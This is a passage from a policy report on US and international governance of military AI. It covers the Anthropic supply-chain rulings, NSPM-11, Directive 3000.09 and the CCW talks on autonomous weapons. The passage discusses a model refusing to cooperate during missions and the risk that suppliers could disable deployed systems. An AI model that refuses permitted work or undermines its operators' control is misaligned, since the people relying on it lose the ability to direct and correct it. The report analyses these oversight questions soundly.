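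The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the majority held that the law does not require a hostile motive, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards.

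The majority's evidence included the CDC's difficulties and a claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

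It is reasonable to fear that a model will refuse, because a model used on the battlefield would keep any tendency to refuse that it had learned in training. The evidence that this would happen is weaker. The CDC was using a commercial version that Anthropic had not adapted to the CDC's work, and the company resolved the problem. The California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

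The majority's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic, because all developers of language models shape their models' behaviour through training. The government might reply that a company that has publicly opposed certain uses is more likely to train its model to refuse them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the decision, asks whether a logistics contractor would count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

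The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found no causal connection between the statements and the designation, which the judges attributed to the failed negotiations. On largely the same record, the California court had found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

Both rulings remain in force for now. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the designation under the first law, but the department can still use the second to exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk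 Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Memorandum 11 and the suppliers

While both cases were under way, President Trump set a general policy for AI suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can do any of the following to a system that American forces depend on:

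- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also applies to subcontractors. An agency may make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it. It must report each exception to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

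The memorandum never mentions usage policies, so their status is uncertain. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Given the timing, that is probably its purpose. Read more narrowly, the rule forbids a supplier from having the "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic's policy gave the company no technical capability to do so. A lawyer could answer that a contract forbidding a use is itself a means of preventing it. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" also leave open whether one firm refusal during negotiations would be enough to end a contract.

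The rule against disabling systems is easier to defend. If a supplier could switch off the software of an aircraft waiting for a clear shot at the launcher, the launcher would survive and the town would remain in danger. Commanders could not plan around that risk. But under this rule, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault after delivery could not withdraw the model by itself, so the government would need its own way of stopping the system quickly. The memorandum partly provides for this by requiring systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

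It also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The developer of a commercial model does most of this shaping during training. To do it itself, an agency would have to train its own model or obtain the right and the means to retrain someone else's. The memorandum allows agencies to customise commercial models or develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable.

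*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two writers for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, defends the memorandum as a sensible response to dependence. The government cannot build the leading models itself, so it uses contracts, its own testing and several competing suppliers to make sure it can rely on those models. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the memorandum's statement that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for AI, and sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this administration to apply the policy, and asks what the country gains by losing a leading AI company's technology.

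Civil liberties groups have a different complaint. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects that the new memorandum tells agencies little about how to protect rights in practice. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and the use of AI to censor free speech, but it also revoked a Biden-era memorandum whose detailed accompanying framework banned some uses outright and required extra checks on others. The objection has force, because a ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law. The new memorandum does order further guidance on how agencies govern AI, which could supply some of the missing detail, though it also orders a classified annex that the public will not see.

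Nguyen agrees that the memorandum leaves open the central question of the Anthropic dispute, which is who has the authority to decide which uses are permitted. He would give that authority to Congress. A statute, unlike a supplier's usage policy, would still bind the department after it changed supplier. He wants the next defence and intelligence bills to include the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, money for independent testing, and the revised rules on autonomous weapons that the memorandum ordered within 90 days.

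## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains the rules on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had to revise under Memorandum 11. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the internal order in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It lists what senior officials must check before anyone may develop or field an autonomous weapon. It leaves instructions for particular machines, such as a goal function or a control directive, to the people who build and use them.

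In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of its directive with the current one, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, likewise described the directive's core as unchanged.

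The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, covered weapons that attack without further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this edit is less important than it looks because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, which rules out a computer program.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or "judgment", but other passages narrow the meaning. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, since it also sets out how the department may field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The judgment can come earlier, when an officer decides where, when and against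 what to use the weapon.

The right level of control can also vary from weapon to weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini specify the level for each kind of weapon and place, but the directive leaves that decision to the officials who review each weapon.

The standard applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if a commander uses it carelessly. A separate rule requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

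### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

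Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks by striking incoming objects
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations by striking objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

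Guns like the Phalanx fit the second exemption when a crew supervises them. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed machines. Horowitz said it also doesn't cover early scientific research and doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

The directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is much like the one drawn in Geneva. An operator may select a particular group of targets, but choosing a whole category, such as a model of tank, doesn't count as selecting targets. Once the operator has selected a target, a semi-autonomous weapon may track it, identify it and determine when to fire.

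The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials asks. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### What the reviewers must see

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it in planning and in use | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow for it |
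| Limits | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator. The design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safety and security measures work, and the department monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
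| Operators | No separate item | They can understand the interface, and their training covers the weapon's limitations |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

If the weapon uses AI, the officials also check it against the department's AI principles at both stages.

Testers have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, probe the software as a hacker would, and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. They must also test any changes made after the first operational tests, to confirm that the safety features still work. The directive requires a standard that fits the consequences of hitting the wrong target, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns the research office to oversee work on minimum thresholds. It also states that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

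The interface must show operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A supervised weapon must let its operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The armed services must certify that operators have trained on the weapon, and must periodically review the training so that commanders know how the weapon behaves in realistic conditions.

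### The lawyers' review

The legal review applies to more weapons than the senior review because it also covers semi-autonomous ones. The armed services must have lawyers check whether each weapon they intend to buy or modify is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Many other states have a similar duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires them to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol and conducts reviews under its own policy.

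This review assesses the weapon rather than a particular strike. Lawyers can approve a rifle without predicting how each soldier will aim it, because the soldier makes that choice later and is responsible for it. In an autonomous weapon, the software that picks the target is part of what the lawyers are approving. They need to know how often it confuses a launcher with a civilian van, which they can learn only from testers. Because a software update can make their conclusion out of date, the duty to review covers modifications as well as purchases.

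In autumn 2026 the department shortened the process for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Its announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for refusing a request. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected version. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that resembles one the lawyers have already approved, but it would be very little time for a machine that chooses targets near civilians, because the lawyers would first have to understand its test results.

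### The launcher aircraft before the reviewers

The aircraft in the launcher case might not need senior review at all. If an operator has selected this specific launcher, the aircraft is only carrying out that selection and counts as semi-autonomous. It is then allowed to decide for itself when to fire, even though the difficulty in this case lies entirely in the timing.

If the aircraft instead searches for any launcher of a certain model and attacks the one it finds, it is an autonomous weapon and needs both approvals. An aircraft that can work either way also needs both. The exemptions for defence don't apply, because the aircraft is searching for a launcher rather than intercepting an attack on a base or a vehicle, and nobody can supervise it once the link fails.

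At the first review, the officials would check that the design accounts for risks to people who aren't targets, in a way "consistent with commander and operator intent". The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, so they would have good reason to ask what the aircraft does when it loses its link. They could approve an aircraft that waits, but they could also approve one that strikes despite a 20% chance of killing ten people, if its commander accepted that risk and the lawyers found it lawful.

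Before the second review, testers would have to jam the link, set out decoy launchers and park real ones beside occupied and empty buildings. If the officials then approved the aircraft for open country, its commander would need a new senior review before sending it over a town, because the environment would be substantially different. A substantial change in the mission, set of targets or algorithm also requires a new review.

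Small changes are harder to classify. A software update could slightly raise the aircraft's estimate of the chance that people are in the building, making it wait instead of striking. Engineers would have to test the update but might not consider it substantial enough to send back to the three officials.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American forces follow a publication on joint targeting when they decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The new version isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in a report that NDTV republished.

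A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates the action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, AI that acts while a person watches is level 4, which they would allow only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles.

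The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It forecasts what forces may need but doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive, so the kind of machine it forecasts would still have to pass the senior review unless an exemption applied.

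Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that act without further human intervention, and it exempts some of them from senior review. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official attributed the claim about the loop to the directive itself.

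The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. Weeks before its approval, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. According to NOTUS, the United States hit the school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Approving the weapon more carefully would not have prevented such an error. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by checking each target against public maps and flagging anything odd for human review.

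### The update that was due in September

Memorandum 11 required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June, by 3 September 2026. The White House also ordered a review every year to keep up with AI, whereas the department's own rules had required one only every ten years. By early December, no updated directive had appeared publicly, and no reliable news outlet had reported that the department had issued one. The 2023 version is therefore the latest known, though the department may have changed it privately.

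The memorandum only outlines what the update should contain. The update must support "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policies, which include both removing unnecessary barriers to deployment and testing rigorously. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk weapons and keep a human in the loop for lethal ones. Requiring a human in the loop for lethal weapons would tighten the rules, since the 2023 text has no such requirement.

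Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

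### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it. The command would supply drones and other robots to the whole military and would join 11 existing combatant commands, the newest dating from 2019.

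*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that an office for unmanned systems, which Hegseth had ordered in the summer, is responsible for the planning. The project is called Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach an initial capability.

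It is unclear how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would need to confirm the commander, and that the special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with authority to run operational tests.

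The directive applies to every part of the department, so the new command could not field an autonomous weapon without the usual approvals. But the 2023 text lists the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies as the bodies that must submit weapons for review. If the new command develops weapons itself, the updated directive should add it to that list. Congress should also be careful about the testing authority, because a command that exists to field robots quickly has a reason to be lenient when it tests them.

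### Whether the standard constrains anyone

Critics say that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to stop any weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition". Three officials could approve a weapon that hunts people in a city for days and call the level of judgment appropriate without contradicting the directive. Bloomberg's report says that the standard falls far short of the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

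Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant the directive to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, similarly said that an AI policy may be outdated six months after it is written. The more specific requirements also make some failures easier to judge than the general phrase does. For example, an aircraft that leaves its permitted area has fairly clearly failed, however "appropriate" is defined.

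Vague standards can work well when the decisions applying them are published. People know roughly what "reasonable care" requires because courts have applied it for generations and published their decisions. The Pentagon, however, told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon. There are good reasons to hide how a weapon recognises its targets, but an enemy would learn very little from a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers. Without such a count, the critics' charge is hard to refute.

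The Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would make the standard more concrete by requiring weapons to allow supervision and intervention, fail in a way that permits manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. These additions are useful, but they cover equipment more than judgement, and NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what the human judgement would look like. The launcher aircraft could have an excellent abort function and still be out of contact when an operator needed to use it, so the bill should also define what a weapon may do without a communications link.

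The term "autonomous weapon system" raises a separate problem. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the term to the drone, although software elsewhere may choose the target and assign a drone to it. CSIS would extend the definition to that software. The 2023 text arguably covers the drone and software together already, because a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. Adding a sentence that says so would remove the doubt, and that small change would fit the title of Tan (2026), *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS would go much further and include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, that could cover software that delivers fuel, which would give reviewers far more to examine.

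### Whether the reviews are too slow

The opposite complaint is that the reviews take too long. Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia fields fully autonomous systems and learns from using them. Delay can lead to deaths. If a new aircraft would destroy launchers more reliably than the current one, people in the town remain in greater danger while it is under review.

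But neither the memorandum nor CSIS gives a figure for how long a senior review takes, so it's hard to know how much of the delay the reviews cause. CSIS also weakens its comparison with Russia by saying elsewhere in its paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. CSIS's main remedy, experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, doesn't require approval for fielding, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

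The directive also limits delays from the senior review. Defences against incoming missiles can skip it, the deputy secretary can waive it in an emergency, and one approval covers later versions that don't differ substantially. Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is more reassuring about weapons that miss or break down, since commanders notice those failures, than about harm to civilians, which may not affect whether a mission succeeds.

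A staff shortage may cause some of the delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, officials said better access to expertise would help, and the division meant to provide it had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Filling those posts and funding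 the tests would shorten the wait without dropping any checks.

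## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules for every country's autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a set of "elements" that such rules might contain. In November, the convention's members gave the group two more years to develop the elements into an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

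### A treaty that one member can block

The convention is a framework whose protocols deal with particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations on binding rules at the previous review conference in December 2021. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead, which won little support. The conference settled for ten days of further talks in 2022.

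In 2023 the members asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same text. The group met formally for 30 days over three years to do this. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a draft proposed by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

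Consensus also affected what the text could include. According to an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had removed a paragraph that Austria said covered manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted it.

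### A weapon and its software count together

The GGE on LAWS bases its definition on what a weapon can do, and includes weapons that search for their own targets within a category. Its December 2025 draft describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". This wording helps with the problem CSIS raised about the American definition, because software on a distant server that chooses the target and a drone that carries the bomb can count as one system.

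The definition doesn't depend on a system's intended purpose, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by describing a weapon as a surveillance drone that can also attack. But it also includes many defensive weapons already in service, which gives their owners a reason to keep the rules loose.

### What the elements prohibit

Switzerland described the text as having two tiers, one that prohibits certain systems and another that regulates the rest. The prohibitions stay close to existing law. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood every "must" as referring to obligations states already have (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

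Existing law forbids weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) argued in March that this rule is particularly relevant to weapons whose machine learning changes how they work after activation. If users cannot predict or explain what such a weapon will do, they cannot control its effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

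In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law". This standard makes it hard to prove that a weapon is unlawful. A weapon that recognises its targets reliably at sea but not in a town still has a lawful use, so the law would forbid its use in the town without prohibiting the weapon itself.

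In August the ICRC (2026) asked the group to add two stricter rules to its draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The first rule would still allow an attack on a tank with its crew inside, because the weapon would be targeting the tank. Designers could build both rules into a weapon fairly easily by leaving people, civilian vehicles and buildings out of its stored target profiles, though an incomplete profile could still match the wrong object.

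### "Control and human judgment"

For several years the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" meant that the amount and timing of human involvement could vary with the weapon and the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Canada later answered that control could be direct or indirect and come before or during an attack.

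In the final week the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". The debate in another United Nations transcript shows why delegates cared about this seemingly trivial change. Israel thought people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain argued that the controls that keep an attack lawful include both people and measures applied to the weapon itself. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

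Although the ICRC has called for a treaty, it told delegates that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. In its interpretation, people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The crew of a naval gun can do this by restricting its fire to targets that approach at certain speeds and angles.

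Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate pointed out that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to react, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a convincing reason not to require constant intervention for every weapon, but it is weaker for a drone that circles for hours, because its operator would usually have time to stop it.

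States disagreed more seriously about whether the measures of control were compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, with only the details varying from case to case. Canada said the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making the safeguards optional. The ICRC acknowledged that "can" requires only that users are able to take some of the measures. On that reading, a commander who could restrict a drone to one hour but lets it search for nine might still comply.

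Delegates revised the report until the last evening, so the adopted wording may differ in detail from the draft they discussed. When the chair presented the report, he confirmed that it required control and human judgment and listed measures for exercising them.

### Limits for machines and duties for people

Engineers could build some of these measures into a weapon, at least in part, but others can only bind the people who design, approve and use it.

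| Measure | What a machine could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Attack only objects that match a stored profile | Decide which profiles describe lawful targets |
| Area and duration | Stop at a boundary or after a set time | Judge where and for how long their information will remain reliable |
| Scale of the operation | Stop after a set number of strikes | Decide how much total risk is acceptable |
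| Intervention | Obey an order to abort, or stop if the link fails | Notice the problem and decide in time |
| Mission parameters | Keep to the parameters it was given | Authorise them and any changes |
| Lawful effects | Apply a numerical limit on the risk to civilians | Judge whether the expected harm is excessive |
| Legal review and accountability | Keep records | Review the weapon and answer for its use |

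The ICRC, Ireland, Egypt and Portugal wanted the text to mention the number of engagements as well as the scale of the operation. The number matters separately because risk accumulates across strikes, so a limit on each strike doesn't control the risk of the whole mission. If each strike may carry up to a 10% chance of hitting civilians, a weapon that makes one strike at that limit has a 90% chance of hitting none. If it makes 20 such strikes and the risks are independent, the chance that it never hits civilians falls to about 12% (0.9²⁰).

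The ICRC also noted that the draft set no maximum area or period of operation. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, since an hour over the open ocean is very different from an hour over a market. But without any figures, two armed forces could adopt very different limits and both claim to comply.

The elements also include measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. These depend on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In the revised draft, the chair explained that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that understanding be possible. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by supplying a clear manual, even if no operator had read it. Operators would still need training and checks on whether they understand the weapon.

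### The elements applied to the launcher

As under the American directive, the launcher aircraft would probably count as an autonomous weapon if it can search for any launcher of a particular model. Its status is less certain if officers have picked out one specific launcher, because the group's definition depends on what the aircraft can do.

Attacking the launcher would satisfy even the ICRC's stricter rule, because a missile launcher is a military objective by nature. That rule reduces the risk that the aircraft attacks a civilian object by mistake, but it does not protect people in the building next to a correctly identified launcher.

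The commander could limit the aircraft to a marked search area and order it to return by a fixed time, as in the control directive described earlier. But if the aircraft had to leave before the launcher was likely to move, its chance of destroying the launcher by waiting might fall from 60% to 40%. Expected deaths in the town would then rise from 2.0 to 3.0, more than the total of 2.5 expected from striking at once.

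Nobody can intervene once the radio link fails, so a rule that people must be able to intervene throughout the operation would force the aircraft to hold fire until the link returned. Under the ICRC's idea of control over effects, the aircraft could follow the launcher and strike it in the open if its commander had anticipated this situation and set suitable limits.

The elements don't specify whether a 20% chance of killing ten civilians is too high for the aircraft to strike. A commander could have settled this by setting a 10% limit, but nobody in the September debate mentioned a figure that would require commanders to set one. Whether an immediate strike was lawful would still depend on the rules of proportionality and precautions, which apply without any new instrument.

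### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what work should follow. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven states at the conference, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement.

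The conference opened on 16 November and ended at nearly 4:45 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The delegates never carried out the planned formal review of the convention.

The members agreed on a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The expert group will develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed on "develop", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited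 by Yeni Şafak.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. But she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

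The new mandate is stronger than the vague 2021 one because the group now has an agreed set of elements to work from and a date for recommending their legal form. But that recommendation could again depend on states that oppose a treaty, and the mandate itself does not restrict any weapon.

### Who wants binding rules

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The previous year, 156 states had supported a resolution calling on the convention's members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

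These votes show wide support for negotiations, but they don't prove that 163 governments would accept a treaty, because an instrument doesn't have to be legally binding. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also easier to support because they don't bind states. According to HeadTopics, about 100 countries at the November conference backed binding rules within a short time. That was still a large majority of the convention's members.

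When members met in September to prepare the conference, Austria argued for negotiating now because weapons technology is moving quickly, separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama added that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon causes a violation. The ICRC emphasises the danger to civilians from weapons whose effects their users cannot predict or limit.

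Russia's delegate told the same September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own methods.

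The United States has also argued that existing law is sufficient, and it opposed a binding agreement in November. But in September its delegate said that the elements dealt well with prohibitions and regulation and offered a robust enough basis for further work. He mainly wanted the text to state existing law accurately and make clear where it went further. This matters because states have joined different treaties.

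China doesn't fully belong to either camp. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed it among the states calling for new law, though China's call covered only the use of autonomous weapons. In September 2026, China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

Russia and the United States are right that autonomous weapons are already subject to law, but the September debate weakens the argument that existing law is enough. If Canada and the ICRC disagree about whether limits on targets, area and time are compulsory, commanders can't get a clear answer from it. Even if autonomous weapons reduce harm, as Russia hopes, that is not a reason to reject such limits, because a more accurate weapon can operate within them too.

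If the talks fail in 2028, supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority can act, or negotiate independently, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either of those. If the two countries also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could set stricter limits than consensus allows and would restrict what its members could buy from American and Russian manufacturers, but the American and Russian armed forces would remain free to use the same weapons.

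## Who answers when a system kills the wrong people

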